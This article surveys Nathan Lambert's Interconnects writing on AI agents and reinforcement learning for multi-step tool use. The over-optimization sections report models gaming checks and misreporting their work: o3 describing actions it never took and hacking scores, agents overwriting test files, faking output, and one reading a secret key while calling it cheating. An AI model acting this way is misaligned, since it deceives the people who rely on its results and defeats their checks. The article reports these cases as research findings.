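# Nathan Lambert's Interconnects on AI agents and reinforcement learning for agentic tasks

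## What does Lambert mean by an AI agent?

Nathan Lambert founded and runs Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models and how labs train them. Since 2023 it has covered the industry's move from chatbots to agents, which are systems in which a language model takes actions through tools, over one or many steps, to complete a task. For example, an agent can rename a folder of files itself instead of telling the user how to do it.

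Lambert came to language models from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error. In Interconnects' *My path into AI* (2025), he recalls starting a PhD at Berkeley in 2017, when deep RL was in its heyday. Two professors well known for it turned him down, and he worked on learning methods for tiny robots instead. In 2022 he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, where he wrote a widely read introduction to RL from human feedback without ever having implemented it. He then led post-training, which is all the training after a model has learned to predict text, for the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). He is now Executive Director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on frontier AI, and according to a disclosure on Interconnects, he has also been a paid adviser to two AI companies, Mercor and Arcee AI, since June 2026.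 He also has a stake in the debate over how much RL will improve agents, because he belonged to the Ai2 team that coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in 2024.

### RL on a small coding task

The word "agent" comes from reinforcement learning (RL), and following Lambert's argument about it requires some RL vocabulary. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a small coding task in which a model must write a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check the result, including one that checks that fib(10) equals 55. The model writes an attempt, and the environment, which here is the tests and the software that runs them, executes it. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. One complete attempt is an episode. The training program collects many episodes, adjusts the model's weights to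 make passing attempts more likely, and repeats the process, sometimes thousands of times on the same few problems.

An episode can also run over many steps, each with its own reward. In the general form that Lambert gives, RL looks for the policy, the rule by which the model picks its next action, that makes the total reward R of an episode as large as possible on average:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

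Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first step, $r_2$ the reward for the second, and so on up to the last step, T. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the model writes fib in one step, T is 1 and the sum is a single reward of 0 or 1. The average reward is then the share of attempts that pass, and training raises that share.

Most requests have no such test. For a question like "explain opportunity cost", labs use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score serves as the reward. RLVR replaces that second model with a program that checks the answer, as the tests do for fib. Reasoning models came from running RLVR at large scale, and the first successes were OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025). A reasoning model may write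 thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before it answers. Given the fib task, it might first work through the base cases and compare two algorithms, but the reward depends only on the final function.

In all of these cases the model acts once. Lambert lists this among the main departures from standard RL, because in RLHF a prompt and a response make up the whole episode, and nothing the model writes changes what it sees next. An agent takes several steps, as in standard RL, and its actions affect what it sees next. For example, it saves fib to a file, runs the tests, reads that fib(0) returned 1, edits the file and runs the tests again. In that respect agents are much more like the robots of older RL than chatbots are, so it is a little odd that the first language model agents had almost nothing to do with RL.

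### The agents of 2023

In his Interconnects post *LLM agents and integration dead-ends* (12 July 2023), Lambert guessed that the field had borrowed the word "agent" only because RLHF had made RL fashionable. He found this funny because the agents on offer were "totally disconnected from RLHF". He also asked when GPT-4 would start scheduling his meetings. He thought the difficulty lay in connecting a model securely to email, calendars and company data, and in trusting it once it was connected, and had little to do with how clever GPT-4 was.

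Lambert expected startups' tools to work 80 to 90% of the time "in a pretty compelling way". At 90%, an assistant that handles fifty emails a day still mishandles five. In Interconnects he listed mistakes that could hurt a business, such as messaging the wrong person or switching off a live product, along with the worry about what a model provider does with the company's data. An agent on the internet can meet too many situations for a buyer to test them all. Lambert's RL training made him warier still, because RL agents with many objectives usually turned out brittle. The new agents mostly ran a model in a loop until it succeeded or hit an error, and they reminded him of the people who had expected too much of RL. He predicted that consumers would play with agents, that narrow products would win customers before general ones, and that businesses would adopt little in the short term while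 their staff kept copying text in and out of a chat window.

Two days later, in *LLM agents follow-up*, Lambert (2023) turned to an opposing pressure, the need for exploration, which is the RL term for how an agent gathers new data to improve itself. A robot can learn by trying odd movements, and Lambert could hardly distinguish exploration in such a narrow setting from what people call hallucination in a chatbot. The similarity is more worrying when a model controls a mouse and keyboard, since nobody wants it pressing random keys on a real computer. But an agent cannot learn new tasks without attempting them. RLHF helped little because it explored only during training and for a narrow purpose. Lambert expected researchers to eventually let models "off the leash" on open-ended problems, and he suspected that experiments were already moving towards exploration aimed at completing tasks as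 well as pleasing human raters. This is a fair description of RLVR, which was named sixteen months later.

### The spectrum of December 2024

By the end of 2024, companies were selling almost anything with a language model in it as an agent. In *The AI agent spectrum*, published on Interconnects on 18 December, Lambert tried to classify these products. He attributed part of the confusion to history. RL had held "a monopoly on the idea of agents". Researchers who studied a machine making a sequence of decisions treated it as an RL problem, and the agent was whatever they were training. But a pretrained language model can read an email, choose a folder and call the mail program without any RL on that task. RL became one way to improve performance, "a lowly optimizer" in Lambert's words. He added that most products then called agents showed no real decision-making.

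In place of a single definition he proposed a spectrum, from simplest to most complex:

1. One tool with one language model, such as a chat application that can search.
2. Several tools with one model, such as ChatGPT with plugins.
3. Several models working together on a single response.
4. A loop over model calls.
5. General use of a screen, keyboard or command line, beyond the fixed interfaces that services offer to programs.
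6. Future systems for which the idea of being tied to one computer stops making sense.

Lambert also divided models more coarsely into tool-use models, orchestration models and agentic models, and reserved the term "true AI agents" for systems that can act freely across a person's digital life. He thought systems that only do basic tool use would soon stop counting as agents.

Lambert's running example in Interconnects was an email assistant. In the simplest version, a language model reads incoming mail, files some of it, deletes some and answers a few messages. A middle version answers more and works with the calendar. The most expansive version connects to many applications and affects every part of its owner's digital life. All three are called email assistants, but vastly more can go wrong as the assistant does more.

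A coding agent from 2026 is harder to place in the scheme because it fits several steps at once. Lambert's mid-2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* shows one reading files, editing them and running tests within a single user request. It has several tools (step two), may hand work to subagents (roughly step three), runs in a loop (step four) and has access to the command line (step five). The steps also don't follow the order of difficulty. The basic loop in the lecture takes about a dozen lines of Python, and adding a tool that runs shell commands gives step-five access without any of the composed models of step three. The hard part was training a model to behave well inside the loop.

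Lambert acknowledged part of this problem in Interconnects, where he wrote that his line compressed several axes into one, including the number of integrations and the restrictions on the agent. Permissions are one such restriction. In the lecture's terms, they belong to the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and manages what it reads. One user can make a coding agent ask before every command, while another can let the same agent work unsupervised for an hour. The six steps put both setups in the same place, though the second user is taking a much larger risk.

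The four design questions at the end of the post hold up better, because they keep these matters apart. Lambert adapted them in Interconnects from an earlier framework on regulating RL systems that he had helped to write, softening "reward" to "utility" because he expected most agents not to go on learning while in use:

- **Horizon.** How long can the agent run, and how does it plan over that time?
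- **Utility.** What counts as success?
- **Information.** What can the agent read, and what can it change?
- **Other agents.** Does the design have it interact with them?

For the simple email filter, horizon and information are easy to define. Utility is harder to define when a user types "clean my email inbox", because the agent has to decide what "clean" means. Coding agents now have strikingly long horizons. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) showed a Microsoft AI chart of a million training episodes from one day. The median software engineering episode lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns, while competitive programming problems took 34 minutes and a single turn. These figures illustrate the difference between a reasoning model solving a puzzle and an agent working on a codebase. Utility for a coding agent is usually a set of passing tests, which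 the agent can satisfy dishonestly by overwriting the test file. Information covers the project's files and whatever the harness keeps in context, and the other agents are the subagents.

Lambert thought an agent's time horizon also mattered for law. An agent that books a holiday has a definite end, so the developer's intention is known and liability can be strict. He wrote in Interconnects that an agent running indefinitely in the background would need new policy ideas, but he did not say what those ideas might be.

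### Thinking, searching and acting

Nine months later, Lambert had moved from describing kinds of agents to describing the parts of a system. In *Thinking, Searching, and Acting*, a post from September 2025, he argued that the leading models now relied on three primitives. Thinking is the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before and between its answers. Searching is asking for specific information from a store outside the model's weights, which matters because the weights stay fixed while the world changes. Acting is manipulating the digital or physical world, at present mostly by running code. He expected every further tool to be a form of code or search. Search is strictly a kind of acting too, and he kept it separate only because the information it brings in is so important.

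He called the whole combination a "reasoning model". The name blurs a useful distinction, since a model can reason at length without using any tools, but he chose it because long chains of thought were, he wrote in Interconnects, the innovation that made search and execution "far more functional". They could help when a search fails, for example. A model that has to answer at once uses whatever its first query returned, while one that writes out its reasoning can note that the page is three years old, rephrase the query and try again.

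ReAct, a method from October 2022, already interleaved written reasoning with tool calls, and Lambert describes the tool calls that OpenAI's o3 makes in the middle of its thinking as the same idea scaled up with RL. This suggests that the training was new more than the format was. Lambert infers his claim from the order of events. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and o3 combined all three primitives within three to six months. The claim is plausible and fits the purpose that ReAct gives for reasoning, but he cites no experiment that varies the reasoning while holding the training on tools fixed, and labs were probably improving both at once.

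Lambert's other claim in the Interconnects post has firmer support. He wrote that these systems depend far more on the quality of the software and tools around the model than on one lucky training run. Figures from NVIDIA's Polar project, which he cited the following year, show how much that surrounding software can matter. Before any further training, the same model scored 3.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in one harness and 34.6% in another.

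This is awkward for open models. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that OpenAI can train and serve a model with the same search engine. Ai2, where he then worked, would probably also train with one search engine, but then release the weights to people who use many others.

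## Why is it hard to train a model to use tools over many steps?

A language model can only write text, so an agent depends on its harness for everything else it does, as Lambert describes in his 2026 lecture. Most of the difficulties in training agents follow from this, because the model writes only part of each episode and the rest comes from slow and sometimes faulty systems.

### The tool-call loop

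For the agent on the Fibonacci task, the loop works like this:

1. The harness gives the model a list of tools, with the name, purpose and arguments of each.
2. The model writes a structured request, such as the name of the command tool followed by the command that runs the tests.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the command in a container, an isolated copy of a computer's software.
4. The harness adds the output to the text. Here the output reports that fib(0) returned 1 and that the test expected 0.
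5. The model continues from the longer text. If it writes another request, the loop repeats. If it writes an answer, the loop ends.

To the model, the episode is one long sequence of tokens, some its own and some inserted by the harness. Training has to keep the two apart, so the trainer masks tool outputs from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In simplified form, the loss for one episode is

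$$L = -A \sum_t m_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t, and π is the probability the model gives it, given all the tokens before it. A is positive if the episode went better than expected and negative if it went worse. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the harness inserted. The test log can still influence what the model writes next, but the model gets no credit for predicting the log. Without the mask, a passing episode would also make the model more likely to write test logs itself instead of running the tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes another reason for masking. Search-R1, a method for training models to search, masks the retrieved text to keep RL stable.

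Keeping track of which text the model wrote is harder in a commercial harness, which may shorten the history or hand work to a subagent. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a proxy between the harness and the model to record the exact tokens the model produces. Treating every model call as a separate training example could split one coding problem into hundreds of examples. Merging examples from the same conversation cut the time for three training steps from 189.5 minutes to 35.2.

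### Tools that a model stops using

A model may not use its tools even when the loop for calling them works. In Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next (Jun. 2025)*, Lambert pointed out that it's easy to tell a model to try searching, but that the model will "very rapidly" stop during RL if searching doesn't help. Suppose the training questions ask for capital cities. The model already knows most of them, and searching adds chances to write a bad query or rely on an inaccurate page. Attempts without a search then earn slightly more reward, so training makes them more common.

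Training tasks have to make searching worthwhile, for instance by asking about events after the model's training data ends. The search index, the collection of pages that a search engine draws on, also matters, because if it returns mostly spam, even a well-chosen question may teach the model that searching is a waste of time. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that OpenAI's models used Microsoft's Bing, while Anthropic used Brave's search service and had trouble with spam in its results. He said that an open paper showing large-scale RL with steady rates of tool use would impress him.

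An experiment from earlier that year fits his argument. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) trained a model in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates through code. The agent learned to consult the apps' documentation and make fewer unwarranted assumptions. Reading the documentation helps because a wrong guess about how an app works can ruin the task. Learning to use web search is harder because the model can often answer passably without it.

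### One reward for a long episode

Many labs train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares the attempts with one another. In its simplest form, attempt i gets the score

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group. Attempts above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

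Suppose a task is so hard that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the model makes 16 independent attempts. The chance that all 16 fail is 0.99 to the power of 16, or about 85%, so only about 15% of groups contain both a success and a failure. In the other 85%, every reward equals the average of 0, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from 16 long, expensive episodes. Doubling the group to 32 attempts raises the share of groups with both outcomes only to about 28%. Raising the chance of success to 10% while keeping groups of 16 raises it to about 81%.

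Tasks that are too easy also waste episodes, since a group of 16 successes has no contrast either. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) adjusts tasks towards a pass rate of about 50%. In one case, the model passed a task about 75% of the time, so it made the task harder to bring the projected pass rate down to about 50%.

Even when an attempt in the group succeeds, it is hard to tell which steps helped. If an agent makes 60 tool calls, takes two wrong turns and then passes the tests, basic GRPO gives all 60 calls the same credit. This is the credit assignment problem. In the worst case Lambert describes, a trajectory of up to a million tokens gets a single reward. Averaging over many episodes can reduce the errors, but long episodes take a lot of time and compute to collect. When Xu and colleagues gave an episode's final reward to every separate model call, they saw significant reward hacking, in which a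 model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the training set-up. They attributed it to noisy credit assignment.

A single final reward can still be enough. The AppWorld agent of 2025 had no value network, the second model that RL methods often use to estimate how well an episode is going. With 32 billion parameters, it beat an agent built on OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) improved a 14-billion-parameter model by more than 50 points on AppWorld using only the final outcome, after fixing two faults in the learning signal. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) also rewarded only the outcome in *Tmax*, a project Lambert co-authored that trained small open models to work in a terminal, where an agent types commands. They discarded groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and sampled new ones to fill the batch. Their 9-billion-parameter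 model could solve roughly 60% of the sampled tasks at least once in 32 attempts, so it had plenty to learn from. Outcome-only training seems to depend heavily on starting with a model that can already solve many of the tasks occasionally.

### Uneven episodes and old data

Agent episodes also vary widely in length. In Lambert's example, the model makes 2 tool calls in one episode and 200 in another. If the trainer waits for the slowest episode, expensive chips sit idle. Labs therefore train asynchronously, updating the model while long episodes are still running. This means an older version of the model generated some or all of a long episode by the time it finishes. Learning from such data is called off-policy training, and it becomes less reliable the more that older version differs from the current one.

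TMax's training ran asynchronously, with a lag of at most four steps, and Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after about 300 steps. Instability seemed to depend on the number of turns. It grew after about 10 turns and didn't appear in pilot experiments with fewer than 5.

One cause was numerical. Labs usually generate episodes with one program, built for speed, and update the model with another. The two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when the weights are identical, which makes fresh data look off-policy. The TMax team responded with three changes:

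- They computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which sharply reduced the mismatch.
- They replaced GRPO with DPPO, a variant that leaves out tokens on which the two programs disagree too much.
- They used 32 attempts per task, because runs with 8 were less stable.

They also tried a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which made the collapses milder but lowered the reward. Lambert says most of the effort in this kind of work goes into stability, ahead of speed or learning efficiency. The paper concedes that its training data may have beaten other datasets partly because it kept runs stable.

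### Building the environments

Training an agent with RL requires an environment with files, programs, running services and tests, while RL on mathematics needs only questions and a way to check answers. Lambert calls environments the bottleneck and lists mundane ways for them to break, such as an expired access key or a missing file that the instructions mention. The model can then fail a task for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, and training will still penalise it.

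TMax shows how much can also go wrong with the tests. Ivison and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro generate about 14,600 environments. For each one, a program sampled features such as the subject, programming language, imagined user and number of commands needed, and Gemini wrote matching files, instructions and tests. The tasks ranged from a few commands to workflows of 30 to 60 commands. A smaller Gemini model solved 42% of a sample on its first try, compared with 92% for an earlier collection, Endless Terminals.

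To save money, the team didn't check beforehand that the tasks were sound. They relied on training to discard any task that the model never solved, which removes impossible tasks but not tasks whose tests pass bad work. For a revised version of the paper, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol audit all 14,601 tasks. It judged that 76.4% had tests that were too weak, 10.9% leaked the answer or the tests, and only 7.7% were clean. The same model then repaired most of them, leaving 13,565. Nobody reran the full audit on the repaired tasks, so the number of remaining faults is unknown.

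Training still improved the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of difficult terminal tasks, the first version of the paper reported 27% for TMax-9B. The revised version reports 33%, compared with 21% for the model it started from. The team also changed its harness between versions, so the repaired tests may not explain the whole rise. The recipe improved a stronger 27-billion-parameter model much less, from 42.7% to 44.9%. A 9B run took two to three days on eight nodes of Nvidia H100 chips, with six nodes generating episodes and two training the model. The team estimated that renting sandboxes, the isolated machines in which agents work, would add about $3,150. In early experiments, they avoided that cost by running the sandboxes on the same nodes as the model, but the two then competed for resources.

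Large labs train at a much larger scale. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese lab Moonshot. According to Lambert, its technical report has one sentence on the RL algorithm and about seven pages on environments and sandboxes. Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes during training, about 400 times the minimum of 128,000 episodes needed for a 500-step TMax-9B run. A single Kimi K3 episode can include thousands of tool calls, while TMax stopped at 64. The sandboxes could be idle up to 98% of the time while the model wrote its next request, so Moonshot built them to pause. Saving a sandbox's state took 133 milliseconds. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an independent reading of the report, also gives the figure of 51 million sandboxes.

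Adding more environments can also weaken the learning signal for each subject. Lambert cites NVIDIA's report on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, which found that this happened because training on many subjects left only a few examples of each in a batch. NVIDIA trained specialist models and then used them to teach one general model. The general model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 44.5% after mixed RL to 54.0% after this extra stage.

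### Training in one harness

The harness is part of the environment too, and a model can become dependent on its details. Xu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately in four coding harnesses, using the same tasks and the same RL method. They then tested each trained model on SWE-Bench Verified, in the harness it had trained in:

| Harness | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points |
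|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The model could already fix many of the benchmark's bugs in Qwen Code, so most of the gain in Codex probably came from learning an unfamiliar way of making requests and submitting work. A lab that saw only the Codex result could easily mistake the gain for a large improvement in programming. But the experiment doesn't show that the trained models got worse in other harnesses, which is what overfitting to one harness would mean.

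*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that come to depend on how the training harness arranges the conversation and do worse when the arrangement changes. KAT-Coder's developers trained with several harnesses, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training across varied harnesses consistently beat training in one when the test harness was new to the model.

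TMax is a partial exception. Ivison and colleagues trained their 9B model in a single simple harness, where it gained about 15 points on an easier set of terminal tasks. It also gained 9 to 11 points in three other harnesses. Most of the improvement therefore carried over, though the team had based its own harness on one of the three. A lab that releases open weights still has good reason to train in several harnesses, because it can't know which one its users will choose.

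### o3 and over-optimization

Even with a stable run and a working sandbox, a model may learn something that nobody intended. In April 2025, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, Lambert discussed over-optimization, which happens when training is strong enough to exploit flaws in the environment or the reward. He divided its history into three eras:

- **RL for control.** Simulators were brittle and tasks unrealistic. In one of his own early projects, a simulated cheetah that was supposed to learn to run cartwheeled forward instead.
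- **RLHF.** The reward was a poor stand-in for what people wanted, and too much training could reduce a chatbot to repeating random tokens.
- **RLVR.** Over-optimization makes models "super effective and even weirder".

Lambert's example of the third era was OpenAI's o3. Transluce, a research organization, had found that o3 described actions it had never taken. Lambert had no access to OpenAI's training data, but he guessed that training had rewarded successful tool calls and that a faulty check had sometimes accepted a fake call as real. After a few such rewards, the model would keep faking them. He also suspected that OpenAI had used language models to judge some tasks, which would make such errors more likely.

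Lambert was fairly relaxed about the problem. He argued in Interconnects that the new over-optimization made models worse at explaining themselves without making their results worse, and that invented actions should be easier to catch than other hallucinations because developers can check in the sandbox whether an action happened. The first claim fits badly with a finding he cited in the same post, that the evaluation group METR had seen o3 try to "hack" its scores, since a hacked score makes a result look better than it is. The second claim is right about invented actions, but a sandbox log helps less when an agent actually edits a test to make it pass, because someone still has to decide whether the edit was cheating.

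Training reports from 2026 describe many problems of this second kind. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) lists reward hacking and network failures among the faults its developers saw during training, and they added a monitoring system to record episodes. *LEGO-RL* (2026) treats the integrity of the reward as a basic requirement of sandbox design. Lambert gives more examples in his lecture. At the Chinese lab behind GLM-5, a model that made slides used formatting tricks to satisfy a layout check, and the developers fixed the software that measured the slides. NVIDIA removes material that would let a coding agent look up the official solution, and Moonshot pairs the tests an agent can see with hidden ones.

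Lambert reports the same trouble in his own project, where some TMax attempts replaced test files or faked a program's output. In a light check of the later model's benchmark runs, Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent was supposed to recover a secret key by analysing a cipher, but it read the key directly, called this cheating in its written reasoning and submitted the answer anyway. Both attempts scored zero, so the benchmark's tests guarded against cheating better than most of the team's original training tests would have.

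## Did he expect reinforcement learning on long tasks to drive progress?

Lambert's April 2025 post on o3 described the model's invented actions, but it was also one of his most enthusiastic about RL. He wrote that o3 was "extremely bullish for the future of RL", because only RL offers a sensible way to learn many actions towards a complex goal end to end. End-to-end training rewards the final result and leaves the model to work out the steps in between. OpenAI had first specialised o3 with tools for Deep Research, a product that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations, but by the time of the post the same behaviour worked on ordinary questions.

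By June he was more guarded. He still expected RL to improve models quickly but doubted that it would soon teach them tasks lasting hours or days.

### Three routes

Lambert's *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published on Interconnects that month, separated three meanings of scaling RL. One was to continue existing RLVR with more data and more subjects but no major new algorithm, which he thought very likely. He expected labs to start pretraining runs less often and run RL for longer. They could also release new versions more often by taking a model partway through RL and adding preference and safety training.

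In *A Taxonomy for Next-gen Reasoning*, a talk from the same month, Lambert estimated how far the shift had already gone. DeepSeek spent 0.18% of the GPU hours for its V3 model on post-training. For R1, released a few weeks later, he estimated the share at 10 to 20%, though he warned that the assumptions behind this figure were strong and probably not all accurate.

The next route was RL on tasks that give feedback only after hours or days, such as scientific experiments or work with robots. At the time, RL on maths and code generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer. The tasks people hoped to train on next would need 1 million to 100 million, with many model calls and interactions with an environment in one episode. Lambert was slightly pessimistic about this route. He wrote in Interconnects that RL would not "magically" train models end to end to make whole codebases more efficient or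 run experiments in the real world, and that this would take major discoveries and better infrastructure.

The last route was continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as people use it. Reasoning models had come from pushing 10 or 100 times harder on chain-of-thought prompting, which already looked promising. Lambert saw no comparable starting point for continual learning, so he called predicting it a dice roll.

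### Could very long episodes work?

The optimistic case rests largely on precedent. Before o1, many researchers expected that RL for maths and code would need a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step. Rewarding only the final answer worked better at scale. The same simple method might also work over millions of tokens if labs could solve credit assignment and learn stably from old episodes. RL is also easier to spread across data centres than pretraining, because separate clusters can generate episodes and update the model while exchanging data less often.

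Lambert thought sparse rewards were the harder of the two problems. Even if there were still a usable learning signal, a longer episode would leave more room for over-optimization, because the optimizer would have more intermediate tokens to change in ways that are hard to detect.

His argument against this starts with the number of attempts RL needs. Models usually see many similar maths or coding problems several times, and in older kinds of RL, researchers build simulators so that thousands of agents can practise at once. A slow task in the physical world allows neither. Suppose a laboratory experiment takes three days and training needs 500 updates, each using results from the latest model. Even with enough equipment to run all the attempts for each update in parallel, the experiments alone would take 1,500 days, or about four years. Overlapping the experiments would shorten this, but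 the model would then learn from results produced by earlier versions of itself.

Lambert worried in Interconnects that research on very sparse tasks was starting to resemble work on complex robots, which had already faced these limits and where the best methods don't rely on training the whole system end to end with RL. The comparison is strongest for tasks that involve physical equipment. It is weaker for software projects, which can last just as long, because a lab can copy their files and tests thousands of times.

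Lambert suggested curating the first trajectories carefully, as he believed OpenAI had done for o1. He expected good examples to help, but was unsure whether they would prepare a model well enough for much larger RL runs. He thought returning to human preferences was a clearer path, since people often have to judge which of several working solutions is best.

### How did OpenAI train Deep Research?

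Lambert argued in Interconnects that Deep Research was not a counterexample, even though OpenAI had trained it with RL and it could generate millions of tokens for one query. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had trained the model on real tasks requiring a browser and Python, using the methods behind o1, and that these abilities helped it take on harder problems. Lambert inferred that RL had made the model more reliable at the small tasks within a long trajectory, and that prompting and a longer running time then combined those skills into a research report. He thought the same was probably true of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

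The people who led the product had given a different account months before Lambert's post, in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, recorded three weeks after the launch. Isa Fulford said her team had trained a version of o3 end to end on hard browsing tasks, and that through this training the model learned strategies for solving them, including how to change course after reading something unexpected.

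Her colleague Josh Tobin contrasted this with a method he had tried at a startup, in which a person draws a graph of steps and a language model makes the decisions at some of them. Those agents failed because he couldn't foresee every branch and nobody had trained the models to make those decisions. According to Tobin, OpenAI had trained Deep Research directly on the kinds of tasks its users would give it.

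This is strong evidence against Lambert's idea that prompting assembled the long behaviour. But "end to end" can describe training on tasks of very different lengths. A model rewarded for finding an obscure name might learn a full search strategy from an episode much shorter than a half-hour market report. Fulford and Tobin did not say how long the training episodes were or how OpenAI scored them.

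Later that summer, in Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, Taylor, who had worked on reasoning at Meta, shared a rumour about the scoring. He had heard that OpenAI needed only about 1,000 to 2,000 well-made rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers to a particular question. A rubric for a review of RL algorithms, for example, might require a comparison of several named methods. If the rumour is right, OpenAI probably did reward finished reports. It would also support another part of Lambert's argument, that success at deep research looks more like human preference than like passing a test.

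Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) provided better documented evidence later in June. It introduced a search agent trained entirely through end-to-end RL, which took an average of 23 reasoning steps and explored more than 200 web addresses per task. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through that training. So a lab could train whole search trajectories, which weakens Lambert's inference as a general rule for such agents. But exam questions have answers that a grader can check, so the result is weaker evidence about open-ended reports.

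### What would planning require?

If longer episodes don't teach a model to plan on their own, labs have to train planning more deliberately. In his June 2025 talk, Lambert divided the abilities a future reasoning model would need into four:

- **Skills** are basic abilities such as maths, coding and using a search tool. RLVR had already improved these a great deal.
- **Calibration** means spending an amount of effort that suits the problem. Some reasoning models used hundreds of tokens or more to add two and three, while users had to choose between models and effort settings themselves.
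- **Strategy** means starting in a sensible direction and changing course when necessary.
- **Abstraction** means breaking a large task into parts that the model can solve, or can hand to another model.

Lambert illustrated the lack of strategy with an updated DeepSeek R1's response to a sample question from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The model began constructing a polynomial without first sketching an approach. He expected it to write 10,000 to 40,000 tokens. A wrong start wastes little at that length, but on a task ten times longer it could waste several dollars and the user's time.

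Lambert was optimistic about collecting data to teach planning. By his account, OpenAI had spent 12 to 18 months building the initial reasoning traces for o1. Hardly anyone can write a 10,000-token trace with realistic false starts, but many experts can write a good plan of five to ten steps or correct a model's. A lab could first train a model to imitate such plans, then use RL on larger tasks to reinforce the ones that work. He called that last stage the hard question, and it means his proposal still depends partly on the long-episode RL he doubted.

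### Progress from repairing small failures

Lambert had another reason to expect fast progress, even without very long episodes. In his June post on what would come next, he distinguished tasks that a model cannot do at all from tasks where it fails at some small component. He thought many of the problems with Claude Code and Deep Research were of the second kind. A lab might notice that its agent succeeds only 50% of the time at some mundane operation, make new training data for it, and raise its reliability to almost 99% in the next post-training run.

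The effect on a long task can be large. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step does not affect the others. Nineteen steps work 99% of the time and one works 50% of the time. The chance of finishing is

$$0.99^{19} \times 0.50 \approx 0.41$$

Raising the weak step to 99% gives

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

Fixing the weak step therefore doubles the success rate from about 41% to 82%. Raising the other 19 steps from 99% to 99.9% instead would only bring it to about 49%. Real agents can often notice an error and try again, so their steps are not independent, but a recurring failure that the agent can't recover from lowers the success rate in much the same way.

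This is why Lambert expected existing agents to improve "randomly and in big leaps". An agent could become far more useful even if the model's best performance hardly changed. He saw Claude 4 as an early example, with a big improvement in real use despite minor gains on benchmarks. But the method depends on a lab finding the weak step, and it does little for tasks that no current model can perform.

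### What happened as labs scaled RL

Four months later, researchers published the first detailed study of how RL on language models scales. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods. They found that stable methods follow an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

$$P(C) = P_0 + \frac{A - P_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

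Here P is the score after an amount of compute C, $P_0$ is the starting score, A is the level at which the curve flattens, and B sets how steeply it rises. At $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, the model has made half of its eventual gain. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its curve flattens at 70%, and B is 1. It reaches 50% at $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, about 66% with ten times as much compute, and just under 70% with a hundred times as much, so the second tenfold increase adds about three points.

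The practical use is predicting how a run will end from its early results. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and accurately predicted the results of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Some choices, such as how to average the loss, mostly changed how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, while others changed the ceiling.

In *How to scale RL* (Interconnects, 20 October 2025), Lambert welcomed the work but didn't treat it as a law like those for pretraining. Pretraining laws help a lab choose the size and data for a run it can't afford to repeat, while these curves help it choose which RL method to run longer on a given model. The study trained on one set of maths problems and left open how to choose the starting model, which matters a great deal. A larger model beat the final score of an 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute.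 Lambert added in a footnote that the paper omitted the "very long horizon" RL that people hoped would lead to scientific discoveries, and that the field was much further from that.

By 2026, however, labs were training on some very long episodes, including Microsoft's hour-and-a-half software engineering tasks and Kimi K3's runs of thousands of tool calls. At least in coding, these episodes reach the low end of the lengths he had been pessimistic about. The infrastructure improvements he had asked for helped make this possible. As codepointer explains, Moonshot redesigned K3's attention mechanism to handle million-token contexts more efficiently and wrote faster low-level code, and the savings helped Moonshot run RL in millions of sandboxes.

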